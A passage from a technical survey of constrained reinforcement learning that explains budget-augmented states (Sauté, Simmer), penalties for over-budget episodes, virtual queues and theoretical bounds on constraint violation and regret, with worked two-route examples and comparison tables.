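The first policy earns the most reward possible under an average limit of 3. The last policy earns just as much and never exceeds the limit, so per-episode compliance doesn't reduce the reward in this example. In the two-route example, it lowers the reward from 5.5 to 3. The agent's only choice there is at the fork, before it has used any of its budget, so the remaining budget is always 4 and observing it doesn't help.

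In principle, a policy doesn't need memory to meet an average limit. Castellano and colleagues cite Altman's result that for any policy with memory, there is one without it that does equally well on average. Memory can still help in practice. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can cross a hazard by either of two intersecting paths. Both paths comply with the limit, but a robot that switches paths where they cross can exceed it, and its position at the crossing is the same whichever path it took to get there.

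### The Sauté construction

Sauté is short for "safety augmented". The method adds a variable z, the budget left in the episode, to the state. It starts at the limit d and shrinks with every cost c:

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

γ_c is the discount factor for cost. Dividing by it lets the same update rule work at every step when the limit applies to a discounted total. In the experiments γ_c was 1, so z was simply the limit minus the plain total so far, rescaled to start at 1.

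The second change is to the reward. Written for an agent that maximises reward, it is:

$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases}r_t & \text{if } z_t\ge 0\\[2pt] -n & \text{if } z_t<0\end{cases}$$

On route A, for example, z falls to −1 at the second place. Costs are never negative, so an overspent budget can't recover, and the agent receives −n at every remaining step.

An ordinary algorithm then trains on the new state and reward. It needs no multiplier or separate cost critic, because the reward critic learns how likely the agent is to run out of budget from each state. Sootla and colleagues implemented this as a wrapper around the task and used it unchanged with PPO, TRPO, SAC and two methods that learn a model of the environment.

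Since the limit is the starting value of z, an operator can also change it after training. Policies trained with a limit of 60 did about as well at limits of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those limits, except that some episodes exceeded the limit. Policies trained with a random limit between 5 and 100 in each episode complied better.

### What the almost-sure guarantee assumes

A constraint holds *almost surely* if it holds with probability one. If the penalty n is infinite, any chance of overspending makes a policy's expected score minus infinity, so a policy with a finite expected score must satisfy the limit almost surely. The policy with the best score is therefore the best of those that comply almost surely. This argument requires at least one such policy. If there is none, every policy scores minus infinity, so the scores are no help in choosing between them.

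No program can train on infinite penalties, so the practical method uses a finite penalty, n. Sootla and colleagues prove that as n grows, the best achievable score approaches the best score under an infinite penalty. They assume bounded rewards, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that vary continuously with state and action. The theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be, and for any given n the best policy may still run some risk of exceeding the budget.

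Suppose route A usually costs 3, like route B, but costs 5 with probability q, and that one more step follows in which the penalty applies. A then earns 8 − qn on average, and B earns 3. A is better whenever

$$q<\frac{5}{n}$$

With n = 200, the value used in the double-pendulum experiments, the best policy takes A if A has less than a 2.5% chance of exceeding the budget. A finite penalty therefore lets the policy take a small risk of exceeding the budget when the extra reward is large enough.

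A very large n makes learning harder. In an experiment on the double pendulum with a limit of 40, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the limit, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again. The differences were small. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, since the ordinary task signal was between 0 and 1. Even with a well-chosen n, training only approximates the optimal policy that the theorem describes.

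### Tests of Sauté policies

The main tests used five seeds and 100 episodes per policy, and the plots show individual outliers as well as averages. On the pendulum swing-up task, the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within the limit in every test episode, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO exceeded it in some. This is good evidence of a low violation rate, but it can't establish that the Sauté policies stay within the limit with probability one. A policy that exceeds the limit in 3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 100 episodes without a violation.

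On the double pendulum, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO met the cost limit on average, with high costs from some starting positions and low costs from others. An average constraint allows this even when the task is deterministic after the start.

In ablations, a policy with z in its state but the original reward behaved like ordinary TRPO with no limit. With the penalty but without z, the policy became overcautious, left much of its budget unused and did the task much worse. Leaving out z did little harm on the swing-up task, where every episode began near the same position. The budget ran down in much the same way each time, so the policy did not need z as an input.

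The Safety Gym test set the cost limit at 20, the average cost of TRPO trained without a constraint, so a constraint on average cost had little to correct. Both TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO regularly exceeded the limit in single episodes, while the Sauté policy did so in only a few. Most of the Sauté policy's episodes earned as much reward as TRPO-Lagrangian's, but a few very poor ones lowered its average. A CVaR constraint on the worst 1% of episodes came fairly close to the Sauté policy on this task but failed on a robot-arm task. Tetteh and Fleming also included the budget in the state, on a busier navigation task, but had much less success.

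### Scheduling the budget during training

Sauté does nothing to prevent violations while the policy is learning. Simmer, the method in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, addresses this by starting with a strict limit and raising it towards the real one, because training with a lower limit usually causes a smaller initial burst of cost.

One version adjusts the limit with a PI controller (PID without the derivative term). The user supplies a schedule of reference limits, and the controller raises the limit when the measured cost is below the current reference and lowers it when the cost is above. Another version learns when to step up or down through a set of limits. It scores highest when it moves down after a clear violation or up when the cost is well under the limit.

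On the pendulum, both versions had fewer training episodes over the limit than an unscheduled method. Neither removed the initial burst of these episodes, which Sootla and colleagues call inevitable for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. They offer no provable guarantee. The schedule also uses extra experience, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies, and it works only if the task can be done at each of the lower limits.

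The paper also applies both ideas to average limits. On the pendulum, adding z to the state of PPO-Lagrangian removed nearly all violations of the average limit, while the ordinary version had trouble converging with the same settings. This is probably because z shows the agent throughout the episode how close it is to the limit, whereas an ordinary agent's λ changes only after the episode. On Safety Gym tasks, raising the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 gave PID-Lagrangian a lower cost rate over training at about the same final reward.

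### Penalising only the episodes that go over

Jiang and colleagues keep the reward but subtract a penalty from episodes that exceed the limit. If R is an episode's reward and C its cost, its score is:

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}R & \text{if } C\le d\\[2pt] R-\lambda C & \text{if } C>d\end{cases}$$

The state includes the cost so far, so that the penalty can be calculated step by step. At the step that takes the total over the limit, the agent loses λ times the total cost up to then. At each later step, it loses λ times that step's cost.

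The ordinary folded reward also charges compliant episodes for their costs. In the two-route example, this makes a considerable difference to the λ required.

| λ | Route A, either method | Route B, ordinary | Route B, Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | −7 | −6 | 3 |

Route A scores 8 − 5λ under both methods. Under the new method, B always scores 3, so B beats A once λ exceeds 1, whereas under the ordinary Lagrangian λ must exceed 2.5. Setting λ too high is also less harmful, because B's score doesn't depend on λ. But for λ above 1 the best policy always takes B, so this method misses the extra reward from choosing between the routes by coin toss, which an average limit would allow.

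Their main theorem gives a λ that is large enough to meet the *average* limit. Let R_free be the best average reward with no limit, and R_safe the best for a policy that never exceeds it. An optimal policy for the penalised score must score at least R_safe, and its reward can't be more than R_free. Its expected penalty is therefore at most the difference, which gives:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C\cdot\mathbf 1\{C>d\}\big]\ \le\ \frac{R_{\text{free}}-R_{\text{safe}}}{\lambda}$$

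The left side is the part of the average cost that comes from episodes over the limit. Compliant episodes contribute the rest. Let m be the gap between d and the most that compliant episodes can contribute under any policy. The average cost is then within d if

$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{R_{\text{free}}-R_{\text{safe}}}{m}$$

In the two-route example, this requires λ ≥ (8 − 3)/(4 − 3) = 5, five times the value needed. If B cost exactly 4, m would be zero and the theorem would give no finite λ, although any λ above 1 would still work.

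Each episode that goes over budget costs more than d, so the same inequality limits the share of such episodes to at most (R_free − R_safe)/(λd). In the two-route example, this bound is 25% at λ = 5 and 1.25% at λ = 100. The bound reaches zero only when λ is infinite, and Jiang and colleagues prove that their problem then becomes equivalent to limiting the cost of every episode. These results, like the Sauté theorem, apply to an exactly optimal policy and require that some policy always complies.

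Both versions of their program depart from the theorem. One, based on the Q-learning algorithm DQN, multiplies λ by 0.95 whenever no recent episode has exceeded the limit, down to a fixed minimum, and never raises it again. This is meant to avoid an overcautious policy, but λ can end up below the value in the theorem. The other, Safe SAC, also allows only actions for which the cost so far plus the estimated future cost is within the limit. A critic makes that estimate, and if it is too low, Safe SAC can allow an action that leads to a violation.

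In tests with five runs per method, Safe SAC had the highest reward of the methods that met the limit of 15 on PointGoal1 and its car version. CPO earned about as much but exceeded the limit, while FOCOPS and a related projection method complied but earned less. On a small grid world with a limit of 2, both new programs met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. The reported costs are averages, even though the method penalises individual episodes, so they don't show how many episodes complied.

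### Ending the episode when the budget is spent

Another option is to stop the episode as soon as the total cost exceeds the limit, so the agent loses any reward it could still have earned. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) applies this to tasks with a budget and adds the remaining budget and time to the state. It treats tasks that allow no cost as a separate case, in which the agent must be able to do the task without entering any region that has a cost.

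Ending an episode when it exceeds the budget can change which action is best. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives an example with a budget of 0.5. One action always costs 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5. The other costs 0.5 on average, but each time it costs either nothing or more than the budget. An algorithm that limits expected cost always chooses the second action, because its average cost is within the budget. If exceeding the budget ends the episode without reward, the first action is better.

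The implied penalty depends on when the agent exceeds the limit. If a robot earns 1 per step for 1,000 steps, exceeding the limit at step 100 loses it 900, but exceeding it at step 990 loses it only 10. The policy may therefore take more risks near the end. In the two-route example, route A earns 3 at the first place and 5 at the second, where it exceeds the limit. If the agent keeps the reward for that last step, A still earns 8 and termination changes nothing; otherwise, A earns 3, the same as B.

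Where rewards are negative, termination has the opposite effect. An agent that loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal gets a higher return by exceeding the budget after ten steps (−10) than by taking a careful fifty-step route (−50). The designer has to add a termination penalty larger than any loss the agent could avoid by stopping early. The critic must also treat termination as the end of the task. If it bootstraps as it would at a time limit, it adds back the future reward that the agent was supposed to lose.

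### Putting the multiplier into the state

The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, which keeps updating λ after training, also augments the state, but with λ instead of the remaining budget. During training, the policy learns the best behaviour for each of many sampled values of λ.

A policy that has λ as an input can switch its behaviour as soon as λ crosses a critical value. In the monitoring task, where an agent divides its time between a base and two sites, an ordinary method had to relearn its behaviour whenever λ crossed the critical value of 1. In one run, λ crossed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, and the policy switched about 8,000 rollouts later.

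This guarantee holds with probability one, as Sauté's does, but it covers only the long-run average cost, so half of the episodes in the two-route example would still cost 5.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, develop this approach for tasks that never end. They store the accumulated violation z instead of λ, with steps below the limit counting as negative. The reward at each step becomes

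$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\Phi(z_t)-\Phi(z_{t+1})$$

Φ is zero for negative z, curves upwards as violations accumulate and eventually becomes a straight line. Its slope sets the penalty for further violation, which therefore starts at zero and has a maximum. This reward is a fixed function of the enlarged state, unlike one that contains a changing λ, and the rule by which z changes is known exactly. When the rewards are added up over a run, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, and the total equals the original reward minus Φ at the end.

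They prove that, with high probability, both the total violation and the total loss of reward grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps. A run 100 times as long has about ten times the violation, or a tenth as much per step. The proof covers finite problems in which the learner knows the reward and cost functions. Because it lets low-cost stretches offset high-cost ones, it applies to the long-run average and doesn't limit the cost of any particular stretch.

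### A test with 23 budgets

Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, tested policies that observe their budgets in a simulated mobile network. Three base stations served 20 moving users over 10,000 time slots. Each station had enough energy to be on for 60% of the slots, and each user could switch between stations in at most 1.5% of them. A policy had to stay within all 23 budgets in every episode.

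They compared two ways of setting prices. The Lagrangian methods kept λ fixed within an episode and updated it afterwards, and their policies observed the fraction of each budget left. The Lyapunov methods used a *virtual queue*, which grows when consumption is above the allowance per slot and shrinks when it is below:

$$Z_{t+1}=\big[Z_t+c_t-d/T\big]_+$$

T is the number of slots. The queue served as the price and also as an input to the policy.

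At least 96% of test episodes broke one or more budgets under every learned method, unless a separate rule blocked actions that the budget no longer covered. The failure rate for any single budget may be lower. If the 23 budgets failed independently, a rate of 13% for each would be enough to produce the 96% figure. Still, the result agrees with the Sauté experiment in which the policy observed z but kept its original reward. The Lagrangian policies in the network observed that a budget was running out, but the penalty for further use stayed the same after it had run out.

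With the blocking rule on, the methods were compared on how well they spread their budgets over time. Stations that use up their energy early leave slots at the end when no station is on. The table gives the share of such slots for the methods with the best reward design.

| Setting | Lagrangian | Queue | Queue with eight times the energy price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 9.0% | 5.3% |
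| Energy for 50% of slots | 7.3% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 2,000 slots in total | 5.4% | 16.4% | 8.3% |

The queue methods trained for only 10 episodes, compared with 70 or more for the Lagrangian methods in the table. Their weakness is that the penalty starts at zero in each episode. If a station has an allowance of 0.6 per slot and is always on, its queue grows by 0.4 per slot. A controller that assigns a value of 100 to being on would therefore keep the station on for 250 slots before the penalty stopped it. This delay matters little over 10,000 slots but a good deal over 2,000. A higher penalty per unit of queue shortens it.

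### Budgets that no policy can always meet

In a random environment, there may be no policy that always complies. Castellano and colleagues show how to find the smallest budget that is enough for certain. For a state s and action a, this minimum budget k satisfies:

$$k(s,a)=\max_{s'}\Big[\mathbf 1\{\text{damage possible on the way to } s'\}+\min_{a'}k(s',a')\Big]$$

The maximum is over every next state s′ with nonzero probability. A policy complies with probability one if and only if every action it takes has a minimum budget no greater than the remaining budget.

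This formula accounts for every possible cost, however unlikely. A robot might have a one-in-a-million chance of skidding into a hazard at each step, whatever it does. Over 1,000 steps, its expected cost is 0.001, and the chance of more than 25 skids is negligible. Yet 1,000 skids in a row are possible, so the minimum budget is 1,000. With a limit of 25, no policy satisfies the constraint almost surely, and the guarantee for Sauté with an infinite penalty doesn't apply. A chance constraint suits such a case better.

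Calculating the minimum budget also requires knowing which transitions are possible, and an agent that doesn't know has to find out by trying. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simple case in which the agent repeatedly picks from a set of actions and discards each one the first time it causes damage. The agent never discards a safe action and eventually discards every unsafe one. An action that causes damage with probability μ takes 1/μ attempts on average to detect, which is 100 attempts at 1%. Damage during learning is unavoidable here, though the expected number of attempts with unsafe actions is finite.

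### The cost of a larger state

Adding the remaining budget to the state multiplies the number of states a policy has to handle. If costs are whole numbers and the limit is 25, each original state becomes 26 states, one for each budget from 0 to 25. With three costs, each limited to 25, it becomes 26³, or 17,576. A neural network doesn't need to learn each of these separately, but Sootla and colleagues expect efficiency to fall as constraints are added, and they note that a Lagrangian method may need less experience. They didn't test Sauté with more than one constraint.

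If costs can be arbitrary numbers, even a fully known problem can be intractable. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), McMahan and Zhu study the requirement that the cost so far stay within the budget at every moment. When costs are nonnegative, this is the same as limiting the episode total, because the running total never falls and so is highest at the end. They prove that computing any policy with a non-trivial guarantee on its reward is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can compute one efficiently in every case. One source of difficulty is the number of possible totals, since thirty decisions that each add either a different cost or nothing can lead to more than a billion of them.

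McMahan and Zhu therefore allow the policy to exceed the budget slightly. Their algorithm rounds the running total down to a coarser scale, which leaves far fewer values. It runs in polynomial time if the largest possible cost isn't extreme, and the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the exact budget. Its cost can exceed the budget by up to a chosen percentage. With an allowance of 10%, an operator who needs a firm limit of 25 can set the budget to 22.7, but gives up whatever reward the last 2.3 units would have earned.

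## What can be proved about violations over a whole run of learning?

Scheduling the budget reduced violations during training in experiments, but it came with no proven bound on them. For small problems with finitely many states and actions, some theorems do bound violations over an entire run. The strongest guarantee that, with high probability, every policy used during learning has an expected cost within the limit, provided the learner starts with a safe policy. Without such a policy, algorithms can still keep the total violation small, but some give up a lot of reward to do it. All of these theorems concern expected cost, so none limits the cost of a single episode.

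### Adding up violations with and without cancellation

In this theory, the algorithm chooses a policy π_k, runs it for one episode, and uses what it observes to choose the next one, for K episodes. *Regret* is the reward it loses by having to learn. If J_R\* is the expected reward of the best policy that meets the limit d, the simplest sums are:

$$\text{cancelling regret}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_R^*-J_R(\pi_k)\big),\qquad \text{cancelling violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)$$

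In these sums, a policy below the limit offsets one above it, and an unsafe policy that earns more than J_R\* offsets a poor one. The *strong* versions replace every negative term with zero:

$$\text{strong regret}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_R^*-J_R(\pi_k)\big]_+,\qquad \text{strong violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_C(\pi_k)-d\big]_+$$

In the two-route example, where the cost limit is 4, an adaptive multiplier can make the learner alternate between always taking route A (reward 8, cost 5) and always taking route B (reward 3, cost 3). The table compares this with a learner that uses the optimal coin toss from the start and earns an average reward of 5.5.

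| Measure after K episodes | Alternating A and B | Coin toss every time |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling regret | −2.5 or 0 | 0 |
| Strong regret | about 1.25K | 0 |
| Cancelling violation | 1 or 0 | 0 |
| Strong violation | about K/2 | 0 |
| Episodes that cost more than 4 | half | about half |

The cancelling sums are near zero in both columns. Strong violation grows by one every second episode under alternation, so it shows that half of the policies are unsafe on average. But the last row is the same for both learners, so half of all episodes can exceed the limit even when strong violation is exactly zero.

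A useful bound on any of these sums has to be *sublinear*, meaning it grows more slowly than K, so that the average per episode shrinks towards zero. For example, a strong violation of √K would be 1,000 after a million episodes, or 0.001 per episode.

### Optimism and the √K rate

The theorems come from work on learners that count what they have seen. For each state and action, the learner averages the observed costs and records where the action led. It also calculates a confidence interval around each estimate, whose width shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n visits.

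Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, used the intervals *optimistically*. Their algorithm follows the policy that would be best if rewards were as high and costs as low as the data still allow. The policy is good if these estimates are right; otherwise, the episode supplies data that corrects them.

But optimism about cost leads to violations. Suppose the learner knows that route B costs 3 and, after n trials, estimates that route A costs 5, give or take 2/√n. A *pessimistic* learner would use the top of that interval, 5 + 2/√n, as the cost of A.

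| Trials of A | Optimistic cost of A | True average cost of the policy | Pessimistic cost of A | True average cost of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3.67 |
| 16 | 4.5 | 4.33 | 5.5 | 3.80 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 4.11 | 5.2 | 3.91 |
| 10,000 | 4.98 | 4.01 | 5.02 | 3.99 |

After 16 trials, the optimistic learner's estimates allow it to take A two thirds of the time, at a true cost of 4.33. Its excess cost in episode k shrinks about as fast as the confidence interval, in proportion to 1/√k. The sum of 1/√k over K episodes is about 2√K, so the total violation grows at the √K rate.

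Efroni and colleagues proved it for both strong regret and strong violation, without requiring a known safe policy. Their algorithm chooses each policy by *linear programming*, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. This works because expected reward and cost are both linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. The disadvantage is that the algorithm has to solve a new, large program for every episode. With 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode, each program has on the order of 10,000 variables. A simpler version reduces this to about 500, but its bound has a worse constant.

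Lagrangian methods scale better, but Efroni and colleagues could prove a √K bound for them only on sums in which positive and negative terms from different episodes can cancel each other out. The bound on violation is again the final λ divided by the step size, so it is proportional to √K when the step size is 1/√K and λ is bounded. They left open whether a Lagrangian method could achieve the same bound without cancellation.

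### Zero violation with a known safe policy

The pessimistic learner in the table never exceeds the limit, but it could start only because B was already known to be safe. Early in learning, the intervals are so wide that any policy might be unsafe, so a pessimistic learner without a known safe policy has no policy it can run.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, turned this into an algorithm. The user supplies a policy and its expected cost, which must be strictly below the limit. The algorithm runs this policy until the policy's pessimistic cost estimate is less than halfway from its true cost to the limit. From then on, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, which keeps it safe, and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward, which makes it explore.

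With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the run has an expected cost within the limit. Regret still grows only as √K. No compliant policy can earn more than J_R\*, so in this case cancelling regret and strong regret are equal.

The constants in these bounds can be large. The bound on regret is inversely proportional to the safe policy's *slack*, the distance between its cost and the limit. The bound on the number of episodes spent on the safe policy grows with the cube of the number of states. For 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps per episode and a slack of 1, this second bound is 25 million episodes, leaving out logarithms and numerical factors.

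Liu and colleagues also treated the case where the user knows how low the cost can go but has no policy that achieves it. Their second algorithm is a Lagrangian method that lowers the limit by a margin of roughly 1/√k at episode k. The margins add up to more than the estimation errors do, so the total violation stays below a constant however long the run lasts. But in this total, caution in later episodes can cancel violations in early ones, and the proof relies on that cancellation.

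### A quadratic penalty that stops the alternation

The first Lagrangian method with a √K bound on strong violation came from Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It uses the *augmented Lagrangian*, which squares the penalty. For a given λ and step size η, the policy maximises:

$$J_R(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\Big[\lambda+\eta\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\Big]_+^2$$

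λ is updated as usual. Squaring makes the penalty for each further unit of average cost larger than for the last, so a mixture of the two routes can score higher than either route alone. At λ = 2.5, the ordinary Lagrangian gives all mixtures the same score, but with squaring the coin toss is the only best policy.

Here are the average costs in the two-route example when λ starts at 0, η = 1 and the agent knows the rewards and costs exactly.

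| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lagrangian | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The augmented method reaches the coin toss in the fourth episode and stays there, so its strong violation stops at 2.5.

The squared term makes each policy harder to find. Unlike the folded reward, the square of an average isn't a sum over steps, so Müller and colleagues approximate each policy by solving a sequence of ordinary problems. Their proof also needs a strictly safe policy whose slack, or a lower bound on it, is known. The algorithm begins by running that policy repeatedly to improve its estimates. In their example of a racing car, the safe policy could be to drive very slowly and stay well inside the track.

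They also work out what a √K bound implies for individual policies. If the strong violation after a million episodes is 1,000, at most 10,000 policies (1%) can have exceeded the limit by 0.1 or more. A bound on cancelling violation doesn't limit how many policies can exceed it by that much.

### Regularisation and the last iterate

A sublinear strong violation means that most policies are nearly safe, but the last one might not be. *Last-iterate convergence* rules this out. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) defines it to mean that both J_R\* − J_R(π_k) and the positive part of J_C(π_k) − d go to zero as k grows.

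Their method gets there by *regularisation*, which adds two terms to the Lagrangian. One rewards the policy for randomness, measured by its entropy, and the other pulls λ towards zero. A single number τ sets the strength of both. With exact values, the λ update becomes:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\big[(1-\eta\tau)\,\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big]_+$$

The reward for randomness removes the sudden switch from A to B at λ = 2.5. With τ = 0.1, the best policy takes A 88% of the time at λ = 2.4, 50% at 2.5 and 12% at 2.6. As a result, λ and the policy settle instead of cycling if the steps are small enough.

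But they settle where the average cost is slightly above the limit. At a resting point, the update leaves λ unchanged, which requires J_C − d = τλ. In the example, the policy ends up taking A 62% of the time, at an average cost of about 4.25. A smaller τ reduces this excess but also weakens the damping.

That compromise makes the guarantee weak. The bound on both strong regret and strong violation is about K^0.93, which is barely sublinear. It was still the first sublinear strong bound for an efficient method of the usual primal-dual kind, which changes the policy and λ in small steps. The bound requires that a strictly safe policy exist, but that policy doesn't have to be known. In small simulated problems, the regularised method had sublinear strong regret, while unregularised methods did not.

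Later work improved the rate in different ways, as summarised in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026). Kitamura and colleagues (2024) lowered both bounds to K^(6/7) with another regularised method that has last-iterate convergence. Stradi and colleagues (2025) reached √K for both strong measures without a known safe policy, but proved convergence only for an average of the policies. In another paper that year, they let an adversary choose the objective and kept strong violation nearly constant, but their √K regret bound allows cancellation across episodes, and convergence again holds only for an average.

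### How FlexDOME works

Zuo and colleagues combined regularisation with a shrinking safety margin in an algorithm called FlexDOME. Their constraints are minimum requirements, so the signs below are reversed to fit a cost limit. Each episode t has five steps.

1. The program updates its averages for rewards, costs and transitions. It adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions and subtracts one from their cost, so the estimates are optimistic.
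2. It calculates the expected reward and cost of the current policy in this estimated model, and caps them at the largest totals an episode could have.
3. It makes actions with a high folded value more probable. This value includes the reward for randomness.
4. It updates λ with the regularised rule, using d − ε_t in place of the limit d, where ε_t is the margin. It also keeps λ below a fixed maximum.
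5. It runs the policy for one episode and records the results.

In the two-route example with τ = 0.1, a margin of 0.25 exactly corrects the bias from regularisation. The resting point is then λ = 2.5, and the policy is the coin toss, with an average cost of 4. In an unknown environment, the margin has to cover other errors too. The proof splits each policy's possible excess into four parts.

| Source of error | Shrinks as | Size at a million episodes, ignoring constants |
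|---|---|---|
| The arbitrary first policy | t^(−1/2) | 0.001 |
| The finite size of the learning steps | t^(−1/3) | 0.01 |
| Estimates from limited data | t^(−1/6) | 0.1 |
| Regularisation | t^(−1/6) | 0.1 |

The margin also shrinks as t^(−1/6), slowed slightly by a logarithmic factor. It therefore decays no faster than any of the errors, and with a large enough constant it eventually exceeds all of them combined. After that point, no policy exceeds the limit and strong violation stops growing. The earlier algorithm of Liu and colleagues needed only the *sum* of its margins to exceed the sum of the errors, which is why its bound allows cancellation.

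The exponent comes from balancing regularisation bias against estimation error. If τ shrinks as t^(−a), the bias shrinks at the same rate. The estimation error is roughly the square root of t^(−1/2)/τ, so it shrinks as t^(−(1/2−a)/2). A smaller τ reduces the bias but increases the estimation error, because weaker regularisation corrects past errors more slowly. The two rates are equal at a = 1/6.

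The margin limits violations by making every policy more cautious than necessary. The lost reward is proportional to the margin, and the sum of t^(−1/6) over K episodes is about 1.2 K^(5/6). FlexDOME therefore guarantees, with high probability, a strong violation that is constant up to logarithmic factors and a strong regret of order K^(5/6).

A separate theorem covers the last iterate. With settings chosen for a target error e, the policy after about e^(−4)·log(1/e) updates is within a constant multiple of e of the best reward and has no violation. For e = 0.1 that is about 23,000 updates, and for e = 0.01 about 460 million, again ignoring constants. The proof, like the last-iterate proof of Müller and colleagues, assumes known rewards, costs and transition probabilities, so it does not cover errors from limited data.

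### Rates at a million episodes

The next table gives the strong bounds at K = 1,000,000 without their constants and logarithms, which differ between methods. It shows how the bounds grow but can't be used to predict the result of a particular run.

| Method | Strong regret | Strong violation | Requires a known safe policy | Last-iterate theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2021), pessimistic costs | 1,000 | 0 | yes | no |
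| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | 1,000 | 1,000 | no | no |
| Müller and colleagues (2023) | 1,000 | 1,000 | yes | no |
| Stradi and colleagues (2025), strong √K result | 1,000 | 1,000 | no | no |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | 380,000 | 380,000 | no | yes |
| Kitamura and colleagues (2024) | 139,000 | 139,000 | no | yes |
| FlexDOME | 100,000 | 1 | no | yes |

Compared with the √K methods, FlexDOME reduces the violation from 1,000 to a constant, but its regret is a hundred times as large, at 0.1 of reward per episode instead of 0.001. Zuo and colleagues say that no choice of decay rates within their framework would bring the regret down to √K. However, FlexDOME has better rates for both regret and violation than the other two methods with a last-iterate theorem. Much of the lost reward therefore comes from the regularisation that makes the last iterate converge, not only from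 safety.

The first row has the best rates. Zuo and colleagues write that earlier guarantees of near-constant or zero violation no longer hold under strong measures, citing Liu and colleagues among others. That is true of Liu and colleagues' Lagrangian algorithm but not of their pessimistic one, whose guarantee covers every policy separately. FlexDOME avoids the need for a safe policy to start from and for a linear program in every episode. It still needs a value for the slack of some safe policy, because the slack determines the margin and the maximum for λ.

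### FlexDOME in experiments

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on randomly generated problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode. Each run lasted 80,000 episodes, and they averaged the results of five runs. They compared FlexDOME with a basic Lagrangian method from Efroni and colleagues and a method from Kitamura and colleagues.

In one version, the algorithm saw only a noisy sample of the limit in each episode, with a standard deviation half the average limit. Zuo and He (2025) had introduced this setting in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, with √K bounds on the cancelling sums. FlexDOME was the only method whose policies stayed close to the limit or below it throughout, so its strong violation levelled off. The other two oscillated and kept accumulating violations. With a fixed, known limit, FlexDOME was again the safest but had slightly more regret than the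 method of Kitamura and colleagues. Removing the regularisation brought back strong oscillations.

These results support the design more than the theorem, because the program used a margin 100,000 times smaller than the one in the proof. With the experiment's dimensions and the largest slack the set-up allows, the proof's formula gives a margin of about 4,900 after 80,000 episodes, although an episode's cost can't exceed 5. The proof starts to bound violations only when the margin falls to half the slack, which would take around 10^27 episodes. Until then, the bound includes the maximum possible violation for every policy, so its "constant" is larger than the number of episodes in any conceivable run.

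The algorithm worked well with the smaller margin, which fell from about 0.26 to 0.05 over a run, but the theorem no longer applies, so the margin becomes a setting to tune. Zuo and colleagues found that raising it reduced violations and increased regret, as expected.

The test problems are also unusual, because each step has a reward of 0 or 1 and the constraint counts the steps without a reward. When the constraint is restated as a limit on cost, each unit of reward adds exactly one unit of cost, so the task is to earn as much reward as the limit permits. The experiments don't show how FlexDOME would perform when some routes earn more reward per unit of cost than others.

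### Guarantees for the policy that is returned

After training in a simulator, all that matters is whether the final policy can be trusted. Many older theorems apply instead to a *mixture policy*, which stores every policy from training and picks one at random for each run. In the alternating example, it picks A half the time and B half the time, which gives the correct average. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that storing so many policies takes a lot of memory and that the one picked may break the limit badly. Practitioners therefore use the final policy, which these theorems don't cover.

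Their paper, from May 2026, proves that the augmented Lagrangian makes the final policy itself nearly optimal and nearly compliant. To get within ε on both counts, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² updates of λ and 1/ε⁶ gradient calculations. That means 100 updates and a million gradients for ε = 0.1, and a trillion gradients for ε = 0.01. The result covers tables of states and actions and *log-linear* policies, whose action probabilities depend on weighted sums of features. It does not bound violations during learning.

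A related question is how many episodes a learner needs before it can return a good policy. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, answered it in February 2026 for problems with S states, A actions and H steps, where the reward and cost functions are known but the transitions are not. Up to logarithms and constants, the numbers of episodes are:

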